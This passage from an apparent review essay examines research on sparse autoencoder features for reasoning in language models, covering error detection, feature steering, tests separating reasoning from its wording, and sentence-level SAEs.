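| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% | 86.3% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the baselines miss, especially in arithmetic. On GSM8K, though, catching nearly all the errors means also flagging about four in five correct steps. The method also needs a lot of computation, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool rather than a practical checker.

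The shape of the graph seems to matter least. Removing the measures of connections and paths lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the measures of feature strength and influence lowered it to 88.3%. Much of the information therefore comes from how active the features are, and one could measure some of that without building a graph.

A classifier trained on one task did poorly on others. Training on arithmetic gave 57.0% on GSM8K, and training on logic gave 44.4%, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored the scores to 65.2% on logic, 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different tasks. But the classifier may have learned which kinds of step are hard in each task, such as those with large numbers or many brackets.

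They address part of this concern by testing arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately. The classifier kept its advantage at every level, so the number of operators can't fully explain it. But steps from the same expression also vary in difficulty, and none of the ten baselines learns from a step's text or length. A baseline that does would be worth testing, because Jaulmes and Alam found that length alone predicted correctness better than structure did, although they studied whole traces.

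Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct mistakes. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then calculated 7 × 14 = 98 without first adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

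These repairs show that individual features influenced particular steps, but not that the features represent errors. The same multiplication feature would be useful whenever multiplying is the right next step, and someone had to understand the expression to know that multiplying was wrong here. With only two examples, we also can't tell how often such repairs work.

### Choosing features for steering

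Some researchers compare conditions mainly to find features they can use to improve a model's answers. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write two solutions to each of 100 problems, one explaining the steps in words and the other using mostly symbols. They then had the model they wanted to steer read both solutions, and ranked SAE features by how much their average activity differed between the two. This comparison filters out features such as those for commas, which are about equally active in both solutions, but it keeps features that distinguish words from symbols, whether or not they contribute to reasoning.

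Steering with a chosen feature raised the accuracy of the distilled Llama 8B model by 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points on four mathematics benchmarks. The gain on GSM8K was 3 points, or nine more correct answers out of 300. Li and colleagues had used the same 300 problems to search for good features and steering strengths. The largest gain was on the benchmark from which they had taken the 100 problems for finding features.

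They also tried a version without an SAE. This version uses the directions along which the activations for the two solutions differ most. The table gives the accuracy of the same model.

| Benchmark | No steering | SAE feature | Direction without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 300 problems | 82.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| MATH, levels 3 and 4 | 78.1% | 79.8% | 82.8% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 73.0% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
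| MathOAI | 78.6% | 83.4% | 83.0% |

The SAE therefore added little here, except that its features come with descriptions a person can inspect.

Fang, Wang and colleagues use a cleaner comparison in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. For each feature that passes their keyword filter, the model continues the same unfinished trace for 512 tokens, once with steering and once without. It always chooses the most probable token, so the steering must cause any difference between the two continuations. GPT-4o then judges whether the steered text shows the intended strategy, such as backtracking, more clearly than the unsteered text.

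The best features succeeded in 76% of tests on AIME problems and 87% on GPQA, averaged over two models and five strategies. Vectors built by Venhoff and colleagues' method succeeded in 62% and 72%. In the distilled Llama model, 61% of the features that passed the keyword filter could control a strategy, compared with 33% of an equal number chosen by ReasonScore. The features' advantage over simpler methods may not generalize, since *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

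Fang and colleagues argue that their features do more than promote keywords, because directly raising the keywords' scores succeeded in only 41% and 49% of tests. In one example, raising the scores made the model write "another", but it kept checking values one by one, whereas the SAE feature made it look for a different approach.

However, the SAEs in the main experiments read the last layer. If this means the layer's output, adding a feature there can only change the next-token scores, because no later layer processes the result. The feature may promote better words than the keyword list does, and the new strategy then develops as the model continues from those words. Features from layers before the last, after about layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, also steered well, and these could affect the computation more directly.

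To test whether this control is useful, Fang and colleagues took traces with wrong answers, added "wait" and steered what followed. With steering, the distilled Llama model corrected 33% of its wrong answers on MATH-500, compared with 21% when they added only "wait". On AIME 2025, the rates were 6% and 1%. They report results only for traces with wrong answers, so we don't know how many correct answers the steering would spoil.

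### What else differs between the conditions

Like the averages used to compute steering vectors, these comparisons reflect every difference between the two conditions. A prompt with worked examples is longer than one without them and may end in a different token. A thinking trace contains more hesitation and less formal notation than a finished solution. A feature that responds only to the word "wait" would therefore look like a thinking feature, even if it had no effect on the answer. Correct and incorrect steps probably differ less in format, but incorrect steps are likely to come from harder parts of a problem.

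A better SAE would not solve this, because even a perfect dictionary would contain features for wording and layout, and the comparison would select them whenever they differed between the conditions. Fang and colleagues avoid the problem at the start of each comparison, but they use GPT-4o to judge features by the resulting text, so a feature can be judged successful for making the model sound as if it is backtracking. To separate reasoning from its usual wording, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed, as the experiments in the next section try to do.

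## Tests of whether the features track reasoning or only its wording

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate reasoning from its wording. They added words typical of reasoning to ordinary text, and they had a language model express reasoning in less typical words. None of the features that went through both tests met their definition of a reasoning feature. They also give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might capture wording more readily than reasoning.

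### The definition

By reasoning, Ma and colleagues mean processes such as logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberate planning, whatever words express them. A genuine reasoning feature has to meet three criteria:

- It is reliably active on reasoning about many subjects, and much less active on other text.
- It does not become active on ordinary text just because the text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
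- Its activity stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

These criteria describe a feature for reasoning in general, so a feature can fail them and still contribute to reasoning. The multiplication feature that Zhao and colleagues switched off to correct an arithmetic mistake clearly took part in the model's calculation, but it would fail the first criterion because most reasoning involves no multiplication.

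### Why a sparsity penalty can favour a cue

Suppose that the activation in reasoning text has one part that is always the same, such as the effect of the word "wait", and another that varies with the content of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues write it as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is random, spreads evenly over $n$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The varying part therefore has an average squared length, or energy, of $b^2$. All the directions are perpendicular, and the SAE's dictionary contains every one of them, so without a penalty it could represent the whole activation.

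With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength (the $\alpha$ of the earlier loss formula), the loss is lowest when every strength moves $\lambda/2$ closer to zero and anything smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes exactly zero. A strong cue loses only $\lambda/2$. But the varying part has a typical strength of just $b/\sqrt{n}$ in each direction, which is below the cutoff if $n$ is large enough. The theorem limits how much of its energy survives:

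$$\frac{\text{expected surviving energy}}{b^2} \le \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}, \qquad \phi(u) = \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.2. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of its energy. The table shows what happens to the varying part, according to the theorem's bound and the exact formula from its proof.

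| Number of directions | Typical strength in each | Bound on surviving energy | Exact surviving energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | Above 100%, so no limit | 32% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

So an SAE can have all the right directions available and still keep the cue while losing almost everything else.

This depends on the varying part using all its directions at once. If each passage instead used just one of the 100 directions, with a strength of 1, the penalty would treat it like the cue and leave 64% of its energy. Researchers use SAEs because they expect activations to be sparse in this way. The theorem shows what happens if reasoning is not sparse, but not whether it is sparse. It also assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas a real SAE learns directions that suit its training data. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylized and say it does not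 fully describe how SAEs train.

The effect is weaker for a TopK SAE, which does not shrink the strengths it keeps. Ma and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case. When 20 of 400 strengths are kept, the bound is 77% of the varying energy, and the actual share is about 28%. Some of the SAEs in their experiments are of another type. Most come from Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection for its Gemma 3 models, and *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) identifies the one for the 4-billion-parameter model as a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a cutoff for each feature. A cutoff could similarly suppress many small strengths, but the theorem does not cover JumpReLU SAEs.

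### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues collected 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other general text. They cut every passage to 64 tokens. The reasoning came from either s1K-1.1, which has traces by R1 and Google's Gemini for difficult mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, which has shorter explanations on a wide range of subjects.

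For each feature, they took its highest activation in each passage and compared the two groups using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{reasoning} - \bar a_{ordinary}}{s}$$

For two bell-shaped distributions, a $d$ of 0.2 means that a random passage from the first group has a higher value than a random passage from the second 56% of the time, and a $d$ of 0.8 means 71%. They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$.

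Ma and colleagues did this for 22 configurations, which differ in the model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking measure. Two configurations use the distilled Llama model with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. However, Ma and colleagues selected features from this SAE with a contrastive method instead of ReasonScore, which ranks features by their activity near ten specific words. Their results therefore do not directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues judged to represent reasoning.

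The candidate features look doubtful even before any test. In six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, the 100 features chosen on mathematics and the 100 chosen on General Inquiry had only 11 to 32 in common. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists. The candidates also separated reasoning from ordinary text only moderately well. In one configuration that ranked features by this separation, a chosen feature activated more strongly on a random reasoning passage than on a random ordinary passage 66.7% of the time, on average.

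### Inserting a few tokens

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most activated each feature in the reasoning passages. They inserted a few of these into ordinary passages, usually three single tokens, two pairs or one group of three. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting them at the start or scattering them through the text, and used the one with the largest effect. They counted a feature as driven by tokens to some degree if the altered passages activated it more than the unaltered ones, with a statistically significant $d$ of at least 0.2.

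For each configuration or range of configurations, the table gives the share of features that responded and the share with a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8). The last column gives the number of unresponsive features that went on to the next test.

| Model | Configurations | Responded | Large effect | Tested further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 45–83% | 23–54% | 117 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 72–90% | 39–66% | 91 |
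| Distilled Llama 8B | 2 | 59% and 77% | 25% and 46% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 67% and 83% | 26% and 37% | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 43% and 46% | 6% and 8% | 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 43% and 56% | 1% and 2% | 40 |
| Gemma 3 4B, other ranking measures | 2 | 95% and 96% | 59% and 65% | 9 |

Across all 22 configurations, 43% to 96% of candidates responded. The conference abstract gives this range as 45% to 90%, but those figures cover only the 14 main configurations, in the first three rows.

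In the Gemma 3 models, many features respond strongly to a few tokens in unrelated text. Three tokens make up under 5% of a 64-token passage, so this is good evidence that those features depend heavily on wording. The evidence is much weaker for Gemma 2, where most of the responding features show only a small effect.

Chance cannot explain much of the effect, even though the test used the best of eight methods. With 500 passages in each group, a feature with no real difference between the groups would reach a $d$ of 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts. A more serious problem is that the altered passages were compared with unaltered text. Inserting three random tokens in the middle of a passage might also disturb the activations, and testing this would have shown how much of the effect comes from the particular words.

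Features can also respond much less to the inserted tokens than to real reasoning. Ma and colleagues report activations for Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 on the mathematics dataset, the main configuration in which the fewest features responded. The average was 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 after insertion and 558.3 on reasoning, and they describe the last two as at parity. However, a few extremely active features dominate these averages. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so inserting the tokens closed only about a third of the gap between the medians for ordinary text and reasoning.

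### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features that did not respond to inserted tokens could still depend on longer patterns, such as a style of writing. To look for these, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that most activated a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text:

- text without reasoning that fits the guessed pattern, which counts against the feature if its activation exceeds half of the highest value on the reasoning passages
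- paraphrases of the most strongly activating reasoning passages, which count against it if the activation stays below 5% of that value

Gemini wrote five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had at least three successes of each. It then judged the feature based on all the results.

In the 14 main configurations, 364 features had not responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of these, up to 20 per configuration, and none passed. Gemini classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Another 126 features from the remaining eight configurations also failed.

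Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B was highly active on passages about counting marbles and sharing cookies. It was just as active on a passage beginning "First, I need to wipe the table", but barely active when Gemini reworded the cookie problem and kept the division of 9 by 3. This feature clearly detects the phrase "First, I need to" rather than the arithmetic.

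Other examples are harder to accept. In one supposed example of text without reasoning, someone works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the pre-drilled holes. In another, a prisoner plans to escape through a ventilation shaft before the guards return. Both involve planning, which Ma and colleagues include in their definition of reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also omit the reasoning they were meant to preserve. One original passage contains reasoning about how to approach a question on the ethics of AI, but its paraphrase contains only the claim that the main risks arise during data collection.

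The search also gives Gemini up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. Almost any detector might fail against that many attempts, including one that is useful in normal conditions. Running the same test on features for other concepts, such as a language or a topic, would show whether any SAE feature can pass it.

Paraphrasing can deactivate SAE features that have nothing to do with reasoning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small and much older model, and measured how often active features stayed active when the text was paraphrased. In an SAE with 12,288 features, those active on at least half of all inputs stayed active 95.6% of the time, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, did so only 58.5% of the time. Raising $K$, the number of features allowed to be active per token, from 32 to 128 lowered the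 average for rare features across SAEs of three sizes from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the reconstructions improved.

This only partly defends the features that Gemini rejected. In a TopK SAE, a small change in wording can push a barely included feature out of the top $K$. Huang and colleagues found that 94.1% of the active features nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Gemini paraphrased the passages where each feature was most active, so the features should have been far from any cutoff. However, Gemini's paraphrases were meant to stop the features from activating, while the paraphrases of GPT-2's inputs were not.

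### The steering results

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three highest-ranked features at layer 22. They added each feature's direction, scaled to twice the feature's highest activation on the reasoning passages.

| Benchmark | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

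The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", and the summary for general readers says there was little effect on benchmark performance. Both descriptions fit feature 578 but not the other two. Feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by 24.3 percentage points, from 75 correct answers out of 198 to 27 (13.6%). Guessing would score about 25%, because GPQA questions have four options, so the lower score suggests that the steered model often failed to give a valid answer.

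The drop doesn't show that feature 1053 represents reasoning, because steering equally strongly in a random direction might cause as large a drop. Three features are also too few to show that reasoning features are generally useless for steering. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* reports an accuracy gain of 7 percentage points from using its features to redirect traces that had gone wrong. It selects features by their measured effect on the model's strategy rather than by a contrastive method. Ma and colleagues themselves treat steering as supplementary evidence, since wording alone can change scores.

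### What the negative result covers

The main limitation is that the passages are only 64 tokens long, or about two sentences at the 29 tokens per sentence in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed. Ma and colleagues report in the appendix that they truncated the traces, so the passages presumably contain only the openings. Traces usually open with a restatement of the problem and a plan, and many of the patterns that Gemini identified, such as "The problem asks" and "Let's break down", are typical of openings. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about features for backtracking or checking, which mostly happen later in a trace.

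Comparison with the Pile can also easily select features that track style. A first-person plan for solving a problem differs from an encyclopedia entry in much more than its reasoning. Earlier studies compared more similar texts, such as the two solutions to the same problem that Li and colleagues used, and this might have produced better candidates. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the Pile also includes academic writing and other text that contains some reasoning. A reasoning feature would be active on that text too, which would lower its rank.

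Of the six models, only the distilled Llama is a reasoning model. The others processed traces from R1 or Gemini that they might never have generated. In the two configurations with the distilled model, 40 features went through both tests and failed, 33 with high confidence. This is the most direct evidence about reasoning models, but it comes from one layer of one small model.

A feature tied to a word may also matter to reasoning. The same distilled model did much worse on AIME when Galichin and colleagues banned ten such words. If writing "wait" leads the model to recheck its work, a feature that promotes "wait" could help correct mistakes and still fail all three criteria. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be part of how a model expresses reasoning, but they object to treating a feature that detects the word as a representation of the process that follows it.

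The researchers who trained these SAEs seem not to have published a reply. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, see less conflict than the opposing conclusions suggest. They argue that the steering studies show a feature can control a strategy, while Ma and colleagues test what the feature means. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that comparing such claims requires varying the verbal cues independently of the operation the problem calls for. For backtracking, that could mean writing four versions of a trace, with and without a mistake to correct and with and without the word "wait". A feature that detects the need to backtrack should activate on the versions with the mistake, while a feature that detects wording should activate on the versions with "wait".

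They also point to a study by Demircan and colleagues, who gave a language model a reinforcement-learning task in its prompt and linked SAE features to specific variables in the calculation the task requires. This avoids having to define reasoning in general, but it requires a task whose intermediate quantities are known in advance.

Even a perfect version of these tests would examine only one feature at a time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may involve many features together, or a nonlinear pattern that no single direction captures, and that a feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' classifier partly supports the first possibility, since it detected many arithmetic errors from statistics about large groups of features. If the theorem applies to real SAEs, though, some of the reasoning may lie outside the features, in the part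 of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training SAEs on activations averaged over whole sentences is one possible remedy for features that respond to cues, because a single word such as "wait" then has less influence on each input.

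## Sparse autoencoders trained on whole sentences

A single token is an awkward unit for explaining reasoning, because the same word can begin a real correction in one sentence and a needless recheck in another. Three groups have therefore trained SAEs that take one input per step. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues sort the sentences of a trace into a few categories. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, look for directions that control reflection and backtracking, using a method called RISE. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, compress each step into a sparse list of numbers from which a language model can reconstruct the step. They also object to token-level SAEs because a token's activation includes information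 from earlier text, which hides what the current step adds.

| | Venhoff and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Average activation over a sentence | Activation at the line break that marks off a step | Text of the step and of everything before it |
| Dictionary | 5 to 50 features, at most 3 active | 2,048 features | 896 or 2,048 features |
| Training objective | Reconstruct the average | Reconstruct the activation, with a sparsity penalty | Write out the step's words, with a sparsity penalty |
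| Main check | Language models rate the categories | Steering | Predicting a step's properties from its features |

### Clustering with a very small SAE

Venhoff and colleagues collected 430,122 sentences from traces for 12,102 questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects. They split the traces at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. One of their published examples begins "Moore, a prominent philosopher", probably because this rule split the sentence after the initials of G. E. Moore. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained TopK SAEs on the averages. They set K to 3 because they expected a sentence to perform at most three functions.

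Unlike a standard SAE, these SAEs have far fewer features (at most 50) than the activations have dimensions (at least 896), so they cannot reconstruct the activations closely. Training fits the few features to the largest differences between sentences, which makes the SAE a clustering method. Each sentence goes into the category whose feature is most active.

Venhoff and colleagues say that the SAE's small size forces it to find basic dimensions of reasoning instead of incidental features of language. But the SAE is trained only to minimize squared reconstruction error, which doesn't depend on what the differences between sentences mean. If sentences differ more in format or subject than in their role in the argument, a small SAE will learn format and subject first.

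A language model, o4-mini, then named each category from 100 of its most strongly activating sentences and 100 random ones. The prompt described the sentences as having a similar role in the reasoning, so o4-mini would look for a role even if they shared only wording.

### Scoring the categories

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each set of categories on three measures:

- Consistency is how accurately it can tell sentences in a category from other sentences, given only the category's title and description.
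- Completeness is how well sentences fit the categories they were put in, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Independence is the share of pairs of categories that it rates as less than 5 out of 10 for similarity.

With 15 categories there are 105 pairs, so if 10 pairs were too similar, independence would be 0.90. The overall score is the average of the three measures, after rescaling each so that a model's worst combination of layer and dictionary size gets 0 and its best gets 1. The best combinations scored around 0.70 to 0.80. These scores are relative, so they don't mean that 70% to 80% of sentences fit their categories.

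Large dictionaries often scored well, but Venhoff and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns between 10 and 20 categories. The nine taxonomies they publish have 5, 10 or 15 categories, and the one with 5 is for a distilled 14-billion-parameter model.

People agreed only moderately with the judging model on the three measures, with agreement statistics between 0.45 and 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement), though these were much higher for clearly defined categories. The judge could also score well on consistency by looking for particular phrases, even though it is instructed to consider a sentence's function, because the naming prompt instructs o4-mini to mention phrases that are common in the examples. Human agreement with the judge would not reveal this weakness.

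### One discovered taxonomy

The table lists all 15 categories for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with wording taken from their descriptions. The last column gives the closest match, often a rough one, among the eight categories that Bogdan and colleagues defined by hand.

| Discovered category | Typical wording | Closest hand-made category |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | "Okay, so I need to figure out" | Problem setup |
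| Summarizing problem details | "The patient is" | Problem setup |
| Recalling background knowledge | "I remember that" | Fact retrieval |
| Invoking known equations | "I think the formula is" | Fact retrieval |
| Metacognitive self-prompts | "Let me try to recall" | Plan generation, in part |
| Identifying additional factors | "I should also consider" | Plan generation, in part |
| Algebraic transformation | "Dividing both sides by" | Active computation |
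| Numeric computation | "≈", "about" | Active computation |
| Stating intermediate results | "So", "Therefore" | Result consolidation or final answer emission |
| Articulating intermediate legal conclusions | "the customer's claim is that" | Result consolidation, in part |
| Validating reasoning steps | "That seems right" | Self checking |
| Reevaluation signals | "Wait, but" | Uncertainty management |
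| Acknowledging uncertainty | "I'm not sure" | Uncertainty management |
| Proposing possible explanations | "This could lead to" | None |
| Suggesting possibilities | "maybe", "alternatively" | None |

All eight hand-made categories have at least a partial counterpart in the discovered taxonomy, which gives some support to both lists. The discovered taxonomy also has two categories for hypotheses, which the eight leave out. It matches the six behaviours from Venhoff and colleagues' steering study less well. Example testing has no counterpart, and no category is specifically for switching approaches. Sentences beginning "Alternatively" are in the category for suggesting possibilities, along with guesses such as "Maybe it's B or something else."

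Human assumptions may have influenced the cluster names, although Venhoff and colleagues present the method as free of them. The naming prompt has an optional space for five example categories, and the published descriptions repeatedly exclude the same five things: hypotheses, uncertainty, planning, assumptions and definitions. If these were the examples, they influenced how o4-mini described the clusters, but not which sentences each cluster contained.

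The categories also depend on the questions used. Seven of the nine taxonomies include a category for legal reasoning, presumably because MMLU-Pro includes law. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards mathematics, with categories for numerical calculation.

A model's taxonomy also depends on how the model was trained. Four of the nine models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. None of their taxonomies has a category for expressing doubt or rechecking a result. The other five models' taxonomies all have one, including the taxonomy for QwQ-32B, which was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

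### Function or wording

Averaging reduces the influence of a single word, but less so in short sentences. In a sentence of 29 tokens, the word "Wait" contributes about 3% of the average. The sentence that most strongly activates the "reevaluation signals" feature is "Wait, but wait." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the two uses of "wait" make up 40% of its average. The tokens after "Wait" can also carry information about it, because their activations depend on earlier tokens.

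Several categories seem to separate sentences by form. In the taxonomy for the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model, "performing calculation steps" contains announcements such as "Now, perform the multiplication:", "calculation steps" contains the numbers themselves, and "outline headings" contains bullet points and section titles. The taxonomy for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model has one category for formulas written as bare equations and another that includes laws and formulas described in words. Recalling a formula serves the same function in either form, so a taxonomy of reasoning functions would combine these two categories.

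The choice of layer may contribute. The taxonomy in the table comes from layer 4 of 28. When Venhoff and colleagues chose layers for their steering vectors, they excluded the first few layers of the Llama model because the vectors there mostly encoded particular tokens.

The categories may still reflect function as well as wording, since the two go together in ordinary writing. For example, "I'm not sure" is a normal way to express doubt. The descriptions are weak evidence either way because the prompt included a request for common phrases. A later section covers the results of using these categories to steer base models.

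### Random seeds and human labels

The features a large SAE learns can depend heavily on the random seed used in training. Venhoff and colleagues tested a small SAE, with 15 features, by training it five times on the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model with different seeds. For every two runs, they paired the features one to one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.7. On average, 14 of the 15 features matched (93.3%). The lowest match rate between two runs was 80%, and three of the comparisons reached 100%. For large SAEs, they cite a match rate of about 30%.

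A small dictionary makes this result much easier to achieve, as they acknowledge. The threshold may also have been too lenient. They report elsewhere that the directions within one SAE often had cosine similarities near 1.0, and in such an SAE even mismatched features could pass the threshold. The directions in this SAE were probably not that similar. In one comparison, three of the 15 features failed to match although the average similarity was 0.85, which could hardly happen if all the directions were nearly parallel. They could have settled the question by reporting the similarity of mismatched features.

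Features that recur across random seeds are evidence that the SAE has found a real pattern in the activations, but that pattern could still be one of wording. For example, sentences that begin "Wait, but" would presumably cluster together with any seed.

For the same model, a person wrote titles and descriptions for the 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's. Venhoff and colleagues report that eight matched o4-mini's, six partly matched and one disagreed. In the partial matches, the person tended to name the subject matter. For example, the person called one category "Calculate physical properties", while o4-mini called it "Applying Known Formulas".

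Venhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that o4-mini captured the mechanism. But o4-mini had been told to expect a shared role in the reasoning, and the person may just have described what the sentences had in common. Both checks used an SAE with 15 features, while the published taxonomy for this model has 10 and comes from a different layer, so the checks support the general procedure more than the published taxonomy.

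### RISE and the control of reflection

Zhang and colleagues used a larger dictionary and represented each step by the activation at a single token. They ran the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 mathematics problems, split its responses at line breaks and recorded the activation at each break. This activation can represent more than the break itself because attention adds information from the words before it.

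Zhang and colleagues also prove that an SAE can recover the true directions of reasoning behaviours. The proof assumes that each activation combines only a few such directions and that the directions are not too similar. Ma and colleagues' theorem assumes nearly the opposite, that reasoning spreads over many directions at once. Zhang and colleagues check their assumptions on the SAE's reconstructions, but these are sparse partly because the SAE was trained to make them sparse. The check therefore can't show whether reasoning was sparse in the original activations.

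The SAE learns without labels, but Zhang and colleagues needed labels to find its features for reflection and backtracking. They had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or other, then looked for the features most active on each kind. In a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, the features for reflection and backtracking formed fairly compact groups, while those for other steps were scattered. The reflection and backtracking groups overlapped, and both were easier to separate from the other steps than from each other.

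For steering, they discarded features that were strongly active on several behaviours and averaged the directions of the remaining reflection features. If $w$ is this average direction, the intervention is

$$h' = h + s\,w(w^T h)$$

where $w^T h$ measures how far the activation $h$ already extends along $w$. The sign of $s$ here is chosen so that positive values strengthen the behaviour, which fits the reported counts. If $h$ is (3, 1) and $w$ is (1, 0), setting $s$ to −1 removes the first component and gives (0, 1), while setting it to 1 doubles that component and gives (6, 1).

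On AIME 2025, the unsteered model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps. The average fell to 73.6 at $s = -1$ and 58.6 at $s = -1.5$, and rose to 131.0 at $s = 1$ and 166.9 at $s = 1.5$. The same directions also worked outside mathematics, on difficult science questions and on KnowLogic, a test of commonsense and logical reasoning.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Weakened | Unsteered | Strengthened |
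|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Reflection | 45.4 | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Backtracking | 6.5 | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| KnowLogic | Reflection | 26.0 | 35.6 | 51.0 |
| KnowLogic | Backtracking | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

Steering clearly changes how the model writes. In the published example, the model converts a point to polar coordinates. It reflects two, four or six times depending on the steering, and gives the same correct answer each time.

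The choice of layer limits what the steering experiment can show. Zhang and colleagues use directions from the final layer's output and apply them at the last token of each step. No layer follows, so the intervention can directly change only the next token, which is the first word of the next step. It may increase reflection just by making that word "Wait" more often.

The labels can't easily separate the behaviour from the word either. Zhang and colleagues also labelled the steps by searching for keywords such as "Wait", "verify" and "Alternatively", and these labels matched each language model's on more than 85% of steps. They present the agreement as evidence that the labels are reliable, but it also means that a feature for these keywords would look very much like a feature for reflection or backtracking. The exact figure is hard to interpret, because the two methods will often agree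 if most steps are neither reflection nor backtracking.

### A direction for confidence

To find a behaviour that is hard to define by particular words, Zhang and colleagues searched for features that lower the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, concentrating the probability on fewer tokens. They gave every feature a score, adjusted the scores to minimise the entropy and used the highest-scoring features for steering.

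On AIME 2025, steering with this "confidence" vector reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. The vector suppressed reflection more than the reflection vector's strongest reported setting did. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues also found that a confidence direction could control backtracking, but they derived theirs from the model's own ratings.

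The most common first words of a step also changed, from words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" to numbers and other words typical of calculation, as one would expect from an intervention that acts on the first word. Saying that the SAE discovered confidence would also overstate the result, because the researchers chose entropy as the target and then searched for features that affect it.

A further experiment combined the three highest-scoring directions and adjusted the mixture for each problem. This improved accuracy by up to 4.66 percentage points and reduced the number of tokens by 13.69%. Because the tuning happened during the test, the gain doesn't show what any one direction does without tuning.

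### Encoding the text of a step

Yang and colleagues train a language model as the encoder. Its input is the earlier steps, a separator and the current step, and a layer converts its final activation into the sparse features $\hat h$. A second language model receives the earlier steps and $\hat h$, and must generate the current step from them. Because the second model already has the earlier steps, $\hat h$ needs to hold only what the current step adds.

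For a step with tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ and earlier text $C$, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid C, \hat h, t_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_j \hat h_j$$

The first term is small if the second model gives the right words a high probability. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. The software raises $\lambda$ by 1% if the total strength of the features is above a target and lowers it by 1% if the total is below.

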